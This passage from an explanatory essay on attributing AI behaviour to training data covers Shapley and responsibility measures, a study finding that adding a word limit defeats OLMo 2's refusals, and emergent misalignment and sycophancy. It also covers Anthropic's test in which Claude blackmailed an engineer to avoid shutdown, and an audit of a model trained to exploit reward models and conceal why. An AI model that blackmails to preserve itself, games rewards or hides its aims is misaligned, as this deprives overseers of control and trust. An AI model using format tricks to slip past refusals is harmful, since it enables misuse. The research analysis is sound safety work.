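- The leave-one-out effect is 0, because 49 documents remain.
- The degree of responsibility is 1/26. After 25 other documents are removed, 25 remain, and removing this one as well changes the answer.
- The Shapley share is 1/50. The document makes the difference only if it comes 25th in the order, which happens in one order out of 50.

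Changing the number of documents that the model needs shows what each measure responds to.

| Documents needed, out of 50 | Leave-one-out effect | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/50 | 1/50 |
| 25 | 0 | 1/26 | 1/50 |
| 49 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/50 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1/50 |

A leave-one-out effect of 0 means only that removing this document alone changes nothing, so the document may still have played a part. The degree of responsibility measures how close the document is to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, and here 1/26 means that the model would still give the right answer after losing any 25 documents. The degrees for all 50 documents add up to about 1.9, so they aren't shares. The Shapley value is a share, but for 50 interchangeable documents it is always 1/50, whether the model needed one of them or all of them.

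These calculations treat the documents like votes counted together, but training processes them in sequence. If training uses each document once and the model learns the fact from the first 25, the later ones are preempted, like Billy's throw. The Shapley value can't show this because it averages over hypothetical orders of adding documents to the dataset, rather than using the order in which the model was trained on them.

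Whether the degree of responsibility reflects the order of events depends on the causal model. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of 1/2 if the model has no variables for whether each throw hits. With those variables, the degree is 1, unless we rule out as unreasonable the contingency in which Billy throws accurately and still misses.

### The smallest set whose removal changes the answer

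A researcher can look for the smallest set of documents whose removal would change the answer, instead of scoring each document separately. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, did this for text classifiers based on logistic regression. Their basic method estimates how much each training example contributes to a prediction, then removes examples in order of contribution until the estimated prediction flips. A second version updates the classifier's weights to reflect the removals, recalculates the contributions and looks for a smaller set.

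The second version found a set for nearly 80% of film reviews but only about 10% of student essays. For film reviews, the sets averaged 151 examples when the classifier used word counts and 303 when it used features from a neural network. Retraining without the set usually flipped the prediction. The method was least reliable on tweets with neural features, where it found a set for 90% of test examples but retraining flipped the prediction for only 68%.

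Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use these sets to contest a decision. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative. Removing a single training example, a negative review that began "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs", would have reversed the label. The two reviews had little in common beyond a few words. The training example passes the but-for test, but someone could reasonably argue that it should not have determined the label.

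These sets are directly linked to the degree of responsibility. In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) studies how to identify the faulty parts of a system. A minimal diagnosis is a set of parts, none of them unnecessary, whose failure would account for a malfunction. Bertossi states that a part is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and that the other parts in that diagnosis are its contingency set.

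By the same reasoning, a document's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains it. In the example with 50 documents, that set has 26 members, the document itself and 25 others. This holds only if removing more documents never restores the original answer, which may not be true in real training. For example, removing documents that contradict the fact could restore the right answer.

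Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several sets may each flip a prediction. In the 50-document example, any 26 documents are enough, which gives about 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible sets. A program that reports one of them correctly measures how robust the answer is, but its choice of documents is arbitrary, like a circuit search that keeps one of two interchangeable heads. An approximate search may also return a set that is too large or includes documents with no effect.

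### Estimating the effect of a group

Searches like this usually estimate a group's effect by adding up the influence of its members. For near-duplicates, the sum is too small, because removing any one of them has little effect while the others remain. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples in the group. The term is large when both examples move the weights in directions that affect the behaviour in the same way.

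Suppose a weight of 1 fits a fact perfectly, the loss on the fact is ½(1 − weight)², and removing either of two documents would lower the weight by 0.1. The slope of the loss is zero at a weight of 1, so the ordinary estimate of the increase in loss is zero for each document and for the pair. Including the curvature gives an increase of 0.005 for removing one document and 0.02 for removing both, which is twice the sum of the individual effects.

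Heo and colleagues compared estimated effects for groups of similar examples with the results of actual retraining, on six combinations of dataset and model. Their method ranked the groups' effects more accurately than the ordinary sum in all six, with a rank correlation up to 0.67 higher. They also used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 66.9 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selection by the ordinary sum.

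The method captures only some kinds of redundancy, because it still adds up the changes that each example makes to the weights. In the earlier example where two documents each closed 90% of the remaining distance to 1, adding the slopes greatly understated the effect of removing both. If the behaviour is the weight itself, it is linear in the weight, so the new term is zero and the estimate doesn't improve. An older method by Basu and colleagues models how the weights respond to a group of examples, but it was unstable in Heo and colleagues' tests.

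### Objections to dividing the credit

One reason not to divide credit is that joint causes may not have separate contributions. If a model needs 25 documents to answer correctly, 24 produce no right answer, so it is misleading to say that each supplies a twenty-fifth of one. But refusing to grade causes loses information. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that causation is all-or-nothing, so each winning vote is equally a cause in an 11–0 election and a 6–5 one. A degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases without implying that any voter supplied a fraction of the victory. The objection to dividing credit therefore applies more to Shapley shares, which are best understood as a rule for allocating something, such as payment.

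Bai and Zhi object that a single number can't represent a document's value, because that value depends on which other documents are present. As evidence, they report an experiment in selecting ten training examples from data with ten groups. The examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups on average, while a method that accounted for the examples it had already chosen covered 9.7.

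Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, describe a related problem with deleting the lowest-valued data. Members of large groups get small shares, so whole large groups can disappear while smaller ones remain. They also tested Banzhaf values, which weight every subset of the other examples equally instead of averaging over orders. On a set of photographs, once more than about half the data was gone, values estimated from 10,000 trained models gave worse results than random deletion, while values estimated from 1,000 models still did slightly better.

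These are good reasons not to choose training data by Shapley value, but they don't show that the values divide credit badly for a model that already exists. A second copy of a document may be worthless in a future dataset, but if the model was trained on both copies, it would be odd to give one of them all the credit. Bai and Zhi are right, though, that a single number leaves out how the documents interact. A share of 1/50 is much more informative alongside the number of documents the model needed.

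It is also unclear which division is correct. In the 50-document example, each document's Banzhaf value is about 0.11, over five times its Shapley share. If one document were enough, the Banzhaf value would be 1/2<sup>49</sup>, as Brajovic and colleagues' formula implies, while the Shapley share would still be 1/50. Shapley shares always add up to the total, which is a reason to use them for dividing a fixed payment, but not for measuring how much each document caused.

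The division of credit also depends on what counts as a unit. Suppose that two suppliers each provide one document stating a fact, and either document is enough to teach it. Each supplier gets half the credit. If the second supplier adds eight copies of its document, its share rises to nine tenths, although it has contributed nothing new. Treating each supplier as a single unit restores the equal split.

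Grouping also addresses the worry that redundancy leaves no one responsible. If a thousand documents teach a harmful habit, each has a tiny share of the credit and no leave-one-out effect, but the decision to include the collection may still pass the but-for test. A researcher could test this by retraining without the collection, and would not need to divide the credit among its documents.

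## A harmful habit traced to preference data in OLMo 2

Li and colleagues planted their backdoor and Yu and colleagues invented their facts, so both teams knew in advance which documents to look for. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a harmful habit that nobody had planted. It arose in OLMo 2, a family of open language models from the research institute Ai2. They published the study as a paper and as *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire.

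The habit appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO training example is a prompt with two answers, one accepted and one rejected, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Ai2 publishes the preference data and saved copies of the model from before and after DPO, so outsiders can repeat the stage with different data.

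### A word limit that defeats refusals

Both the SFT and DPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter model refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. If the user adds "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, the SFT model still refuses, but the DPO model complies in 95% of attempts.

Goodfire found the pattern in a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations and took 120 test prompts from it, each combining a harmful request with an instruction about length, tone or format. The rate of harmful replies rose sharply from the SFT model to the DPO model, but only when the prompt included the instruction. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-weight model. The SFT and DPO models differ only by the DPO stage, so this is good evidence that DPO caused the increase, but it doesn't show which of the 378,000 preference pairs contributed.

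### From activations to a ranking

To rank the pairs, the researchers compared the model's activations on different answers:

1. They collected examples of the habit. Another model, Grok 4, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the 150 that drew a harmful reply only from the DPO model and only with a formatting instruction attached.
2. For each of these prompts, they ran the DPO model's harmful reply and the SFT model's refusal through the SFT model. They averaged the layer 20 activations over each reply and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful reply's. The mean of the 150 differences is a single direction, the probe.
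3. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activation from the accepted answer's in the same way.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe, which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

As a check, they added the probe to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present. The direction can therefore produce the habit, but this doesn't show that the model learned the habit from preference pairs that point along it.

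In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected answer refused. One such request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the opposite pattern. In one, the accepted answer refused to write exaggerated insults. Training on the dataset therefore encouraged both compliance and refusal, and the finished model reflects the balance between them.

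The ranking measures how closely a pair resembles the habit. It involves no training, so the researchers had to retrain the model to find out whether the pairs had any effect.

### Removing pairs and swapping their labels

They changed the data, repeated DPO from the SFT model, and compared the result with a model retrained on the original data.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful replies | Side effects |
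|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | slightly more refusals of harmless requests and a small drop in maths scores |
| Drop every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | no significant change in maths scores |

The probe's ranking was compared with two others. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The other adapted LESS, a method that compares gradients. The probe's ranking reduced the habit most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better when the fewest pairs were removed. So the probe was good at finding a large group of pairs that contributed to the habit, but the pairs it ranked highest were not the most damaging. Once the probe was built, ranking the data with it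 cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

Removal and swapping test different alternatives. Let d be how far training has raised the log-odds of the complying answer over the refusing one. If the accepted answer complies, the pair's DPO loss is

log(1 + e<sup>−βd</sup>)

where β is a constant that controls the strength of the update. At the start of training, d is 0 and the pair pushes it up with a strength of β/2. Removing the pair reduces this push to 0. Swapping the answers changes it to −β/2, so the pair now teaches refusal.

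The removal result supports the claim that the model would have given 63% fewer harmful replies to these prompts if Ai2 had left the pairs out. The swapping result supports a claim about what would have happened if the labels had been reversed. Some of the 78% fall after swapping comes from the reversed pairs training the model to refuse, which leaving the pairs out would not have done, so the figure doesn't mean that the original pairs caused 78% of the habit.

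Goodfire takes the success of swapping as evidence that the data contain systematically mislabelled pairs. Reading the top-ranked pairs gives some support for this, but the retraining result gives little, because teaching a model to refuse more often should reduce harmful replies whether or not the original labels were mistakes. GPT-4o graded several models' answers, and the highest-scoring answer became the accepted one. Whether GPT-4o should have preferred a refusal to a rude poem depends on how the trained model ought to behave.

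The 84% figure also needs careful interpretation. Twenty models wrote the answers in the dataset, and the researchers dropped the four whose accepted answers appeared most often among the top-ranked pairs. If all twenty models contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first test. The bigger fall therefore doesn't show that these models' pairs were more harmful than the 30,000 top-ranked ones. Different ranking methods also selected different sets of four models. But developers do have to decide which models' answers to include, and the test corresponds to that decision.

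### What retraining shows

The removal test is a but-for test of the 30,000 pairs as a group, like Li and colleagues' removal of suspected backdoor examples. It holds fixed the starting model, the rest of the data and the training procedure. It doesn't show that each pair contributed.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Suppose that DPO raised the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 40%, and that retraining without the pairs gave a rate of 15%. The rate would have fallen by 63%, but the pairs would account for 71% of the rise that DPO caused. Both figures would be averages over 120 prompts, so they wouldn't establish what caused any particular reply, just as an averaged patching score doesn't.

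Chance can also produce differences between training runs. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering a nonsense word with a code word. Under identical settings, three runs with different random seeds produced the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the answers that had earned a reward for the code word lowered the habit's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect in any of them. Goodfire also compared its rankings with random removal, which rules out the smaller dataset as the explanation, but ruling out chance requires repeated runs.

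Even a well-replicated removal test can't identify which property of the pairs mattered. An accepted answer that complies with a harmful request may also be longer than the refusal, follow a formatting instruction or play along with a fictional scenario, and removing the pair removes all of these at once. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to separate such properties by looking for groups of learned features that are more active in accepted answers than in rejected ones. They predict that training will strengthen these features. On Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, their predictions explained about 90% of the variance in how much the features changed.

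Dolci also weakened refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of this research, links the problem to pairs in which a fictional setting, such as a world without ethics, is used to excuse a harmful request. Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the decline to these pairs.

One of Bhalla and colleagues' interventions leaves every pair in place and changes only the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × score for the concept

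Here λ sets the strength of the correction. If the behaviour then disappears, this is better evidence about the concept than removing whole pairs would provide, although the score may also respond to other features that occur with the concept. In tests, the correction substantially reduced planted traits, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. Still, a pattern in the data can predict a behaviour without providing a way to prevent it. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, but none of their interventions fully removed the flattery.

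### A habit spread across the dataset

Removing top-ranked pairs can also fail to reduce a behaviour that the data did cause. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method had little effect.

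Almost none of the pairs resembled the behaviour. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the accepted and rejected answers both did as the user asked. The behaviour depended instead on which models had written the answers. In about half of the data, a large model that often gave in to users had written every accepted answer, and a small model that rarely did so had written every rejected one. When Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates.

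Training on the half with these two writers gave a rate of 35%. Reversing all of its labels gave 0.6%, far below the 12% from before DPO. This confirms that swapping labels does more than remove the effect of the original ones, because the reversed data trained the model to keep its position. It also shows that the choice of writer for each side had a large effect, even though removing the pairs that seemed most relevant did not.

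Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the dataset. The failed removal alone wouldn't establish this, since the probe might have ranked the pairs badly. Their explanation is more convincing because changing the writers had an effect and a second selection method also failed to find an especially sycophantic subset.

### Concept Influence

Ordinary influence functions usually estimate how a training example affects the loss on a particular reply, so they often favour examples that share its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the reply with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept such as "evil". If f = v · a(test prompt) is the strength of that concept on a test prompt, their score for a training example with loss L is

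∇f<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L

This has the same form as the influence function, with the concept's activation as the behaviour. They then show that two faster methods are simplifications of it. Dropping the Hessian, and ignoring how changes to the weights connect the two prompts, leads to a score roughly proportional to

v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

which is called the projection difference. Xiao and Aranguri's score is a close relative, with the rejected answer in place of the model's own. Leaving out the second term as well gives the vector filter, which simply measures how strongly the training answer expresses the concept. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the work of estimating the Hessian. The saving has a cost, because the simplified scores no longer model how training would change the weights.

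Kowal and colleagues tested all these methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on four datasets (extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths), each mixed with an equal amount of harmless data. For each method, they retrained once without the highest-scoring examples, which should make the model less "evil", and once without the lowest-scoring ones, which should make it more "evil".

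Concept Influence separated the two outcomes better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a small, high-scoring subset produced about 10%.

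Half of each dataset was harmless, so a method could pass both tests by separating harmful examples from harmless ones, without estimating how much each harmful example contributed.

### When every example is harmful

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, avoided this problem by using only bad advice. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its replies to general test questions were misaligned. They then tested the effect of removing 20% of the examples, running each test 12 times with different starting values and data orders. Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

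A model trained only on the lowest-scoring examples still became misaligned. The same advice could therefore cause misalignment by itself and reduce it when mixed with worse advice.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples mattered more. Advice with high influence scores tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

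The rankings also varied between models. Influence scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Removing examples from OLMo's training data generally had less effect when Paulo and colleagues chose them using other models' scores instead of OLMo's own.

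## Did stories about evil AI cause Claude's blackmail?

Nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Claude, the company's family of language models, on different data, as outsiders did with OLMo 2. To learn why Claude misbehaves, the public depends on the experiments that Anthropic chooses to run and report, and on journalists' summaries of them.

### The test and the headlines

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in a fictional company. The model had access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). In most runs it resorted to blackmail. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on models from many developers. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes one in which Claude monitors email at a company called Summit Bridge,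 where an executive named Kyle Johnson plans to shut it down. Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic said in its report on these tests, *Agentic misalignment*, that it knew of no such case in real use.

In May 2026 Anthropic said on X that it believed the "original source" of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). Other reports put it more strongly. Ars Technica, in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), wrote that Anthropic thought the behaviour was "primarily the result" of training on such text, and Futurism accused the company of blaming "the internet at large".

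### What Anthropic tested

The technical post behind these reports is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training to improve Claude's capabilities.
- Safety training had gaps, so in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

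Anthropic's researchers now think that gaps in Claude 4's safety training were "largely responsible" for the blackmail. Nearly all the safety data consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. The researchers make a weaker claim about fiction, writing that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter version for general readers, doesn't mention stories about evil AI as a source.

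Most of the experiments tested ways to reduce the behaviour:

| Training added | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, with stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

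The first three rows are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, all with Claude Sonnet 4. The last row is for blackmail alone.

All these experiments added something to the training, and none removed text about evil AI. They are good evidence that different safety training would have made blackmail rarer. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they also lowered its rate when Kutasov and colleagues used them without the other documents, so the model's general expectations about AI characters seem to matter. But a story about a kind AI could counteract a harmful tendency whatever caused that tendency. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, it could have learned what comes next from thrillers about human blackmailers.

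In a sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was given a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the name, but it doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from.

They argue against the other two explanations because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning. But the runs they report, on a smaller model and on the base model of Sonnet 4, used only tasks chosen to improve safety. These runs therefore can't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

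The gap in safety training could also have left in place a tendency that didn't come from stories about evil AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model became broadly misaligned in connection with reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work was scored). Standard safety training made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting on its own. Changing what the model had read about reward hacking removed the wider misalignment, so text mattered there too, but the misalignment did not come from text alone.

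### Removing the text from smaller models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did remove text about AI from training data, though for much smaller models. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which removed most discussion of AI along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

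The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

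| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar fall on the other questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers. But like Anthropic's own experiments, this result shows the effect of adding good examples. The filtered model is better evidence about the effect of text already on the web. Removing that text lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, so the text did contribute. However, the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil AI. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so a rate of 45% isn't in itself a sign of bad intentions.

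All four models then went through the same later training, using supervised examples and preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with extra good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. When they instead added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. They could do only one training run per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

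### From small models to Claude

These results support the general claim that text about AI can affect how aligned a model is. The claim about Claude concerns a particular case, and either claim can be true without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, although hitting trees doesn't generally cause holes-in-one. Conversely, smoking causes cancer, but a particular smoker's cancer may have another cause.

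The filtering result is also an average across answers. Even if Claude responded to filtering in the same way, we couldn't tell whether it would still have made a given threat to Kyle Johnson if the text had been filtered out.

There are also reasons to doubt that Claude would respond in the same way. It is far more capable than these models, which could only choose between two written options and couldn't have carried out the blackmail test. Its later training was also different, and in the model with extra bad examples, later training reversed an effect of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* makes Anthropic's suggestion more plausible, but testing it would require training a version of Claude without the text and running the same scenario.

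### Three conditions for one threat

Suppose that Anthropic is right about the text. A simple model of the blackmail then has three conditions. Let T be 1 if text about evil AI gave the model the tendency, G be 1 if safety training covered situations where the model acts on its own, and S be 1 if the scenario offered blackmail as the only way to avoid being shut down. The model blackmails someone if

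B = T and S and not G

In the test, T and S were 1 and G was 0. Changing any one of them prevents the blackmail, so the text, the scenario and the gap in safety training all pass the but-for test.

The evidence for these possible causes is uneven. No experiment on Claude has tested whether the text contributed. The evidence for the gap is the table's results for added training and Anthropic's report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Anthropic changed several things at once, and it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the test. The evidence for the scenario is that Anthropic deliberately left the models no way to achieve their goals except blackmail, and found that they preferred ethical means when they had them.

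Headlines nevertheless attribute the behaviour to the training text alone, even though Anthropic told general readers both that it came from the pretrained model and that later training failed to discourage it.

### The gardener and the Queen

The gap in safety training is an omission. The usual philosophical example is a gardener who fails to water a plant, and the plant dies. *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* points out that the gardener's omission isn't the nap he took instead, because the plant would also have died if he had watched the news rather than napped. Likewise, no particular step in Claude's training was the omission.

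Under the but-for test, the gardener's failure to water the plants is a cause of their death, but so is the Queen's. By the same test, rival companies' failure to send Anthropic better safety data was a cause of Claude's blackmail.

Beebee (2004) considers why we single out some omissions as causes. Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids but stops, and they die. We blame her omission rather than the other neighbours' because hers is unusual. Sometimes duty matters more than habit. If a dog goes blind because its owner ignored an eye infection, we count the owner's neglect as a cause even if he has always neglected the dog. Foreseeability can matter too, as a drug company's failure to warn of a side effect seems to be a cause of injury only if the company could have foreseen the side effect.

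Beebee concludes that people ordinarily call an omission a cause if the outcome depends on it and it either is abnormal or violates some norm. She herself thinks omissions can explain outcomes but never cause them.

### Ranking possibilities by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build normality into a formal definition. They start with the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition and use the word "witness" for the possibility that shows a candidate to be a cause, because the outcome doesn't occur in it. They then rank possibilities by how normal they are and add two rules:

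1. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.
2. The more normal a cause's best witness, the better a cause it is.

Their main example is a homeowner's flowers, which die in hot weather because a neighbour doesn't water them. The witness for the heat is a cool spell without watering. The witness for the neighbour's omission is a hot spell with watering. Philosophers who disagree about omissions can accept the same equation and rank these possibilities differently:

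| View of omissions | Ranking, most normal first | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | cool spell; actual events; watering | no |
| Lesser causes | cool spell; watering; actual events | yes, but the heat is a better one |
| Full causes | cool spell and watering equal; actual events | yes, as much as the heat |
| Causes if they breach a duty | watering at least as normal as actual events only if the neighbour had a duty | only with a duty |

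Experiments suggest that people reason somewhat like this. In one, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who later has none left to take an important message. Only assistants are allowed to take the pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, people on average rated the claim that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 and the same claim about the assistant at −1.2, although the outcome depended equally on both. An independent replication found a smaller difference in the same direction.

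### What was normal for Claude

For Claude, the witness for the text about evil AI is a model given the same safety training but not trained on that text. The witness for the omission in safety training is a model trained on the same text, but with safety training that covered acting alone. Which of the two is the better cause depends on what we expect of a developer.

If training on unfiltered web text is normal, the text is a background condition, like the oxygen in a house fire. A developer who releases a model that can act on its own ought to train it for that, so the failure to do so is the better cause. If we instead expect developers to check the text they train models on, as a laboratory might keep oxygen out of a chamber, the text becomes a better candidate. But the comparison is then with a case in which Anthropic filtered the data, so the text is evidence of another omission by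 Anthropic. Blaming the internet requires comparison with a world in which people never wrote the stories, which is a much stranger possibility given how long they have been writing them.

We could also define "normal" as common practice in early 2025. If developers commonly used unfiltered text and chat-based safety training at that time, the witnesses for the text and the omission are both less normal than what happened, so neither is a cause. The scenario is still a cause, because an office where an AI has some honest way to object is more normal than one where it has none. Someone who tests models might answer that extreme conditions are normal in a safety test, as crashes are in a crash test.

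Halpern and Hitchcock mention a proposal by Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe that we single out causes partly to find good targets for correction. On this proposal, Anthropic's engineers would single out the omission in safety training, because they can change that training more easily than the web. A novelist or a regulator might reasonably choose a different cause.

### Values in a causal claim

Many philosophers object that causation shouldn't depend on such expectations. Beebee argues that if it did, two people with different standards for what a drug company should foresee would disagree about what its silence caused, even if they agreed about everything that happened. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* describes an "egalitarian" concept of causation, on which everything an outcome depends on is equally one of its causes. On that concept, if the model above is right, the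 text, the omission and the scenario all caused the blackmail, and choosing one only reflects our interests.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective once we have chosen suitable variables. Norms affect only the judgement of actual causation, not what would happen if Anthropic filtered its data. People use that judgement largely to assign responsibility, where values are appropriate. A norm can also be "defended and criticized on rational grounds", as when a lawyer has to argue for the standard by which a defendant caused some harm.

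Halpern and Hitchcock add that equations alone give odd results. Suppose that an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This has the same form as the equation for the two fires, so treating the cases alike would make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival. The normality ranking avoids this because the antidote makes a difference only if someone adds poison, which isn't at least as normal as what happened. They acknowledge that adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison would also solve the problem.

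Their reply is persuasive when people state the norm they are using. "Evil-AI stories caused the blackmail" includes a judgement about what Anthropic could be expected to filter or train against, and readers can't dispute that standard if nobody states it. We must also be able to apply the norm before knowing the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock's example "don't cause problems" fails this test because we would need to know who caused the problem to know who broke the rule. "Don't train a model in ways that cause blackmail" fails for the same reason. "Before release, train the model for every setting in which customers will use it" passes because anyone with access to Anthropic's training records could check whether the company had done so.

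## Audits that set out to find why a model misbehaved

In an alignment audit, investigators try to establish whether a model has harmful aims or tendencies and where they come from. Nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so a correct audit is hard to distinguish from one that is only plausible. Anthropic's explanation of Claude's blackmail has this problem. Some researchers therefore practise on models in which a colleague has planted the cause.

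When a behaviour has redundant causes, an auditor who tests suspected causes one at a time may wrongly rule out all of them, as can happen in a circuit search. Positive findings are more reliable, because if removing a suspected cause stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on that cause, whatever backups the model has.

### A hidden aim in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim concerned reward models, which stand in for human judges and score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers planted it in three parts:

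- They trained Haiku on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional errors that reward models make. One was a habit of giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette.
- They trained it to exploit 47 of these errors.
- They trained it never to admit why it did so.

Haiku then also exploited the five remaining errors and new ones that the researchers introduced only during testing. The researchers concluded that Haiku had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

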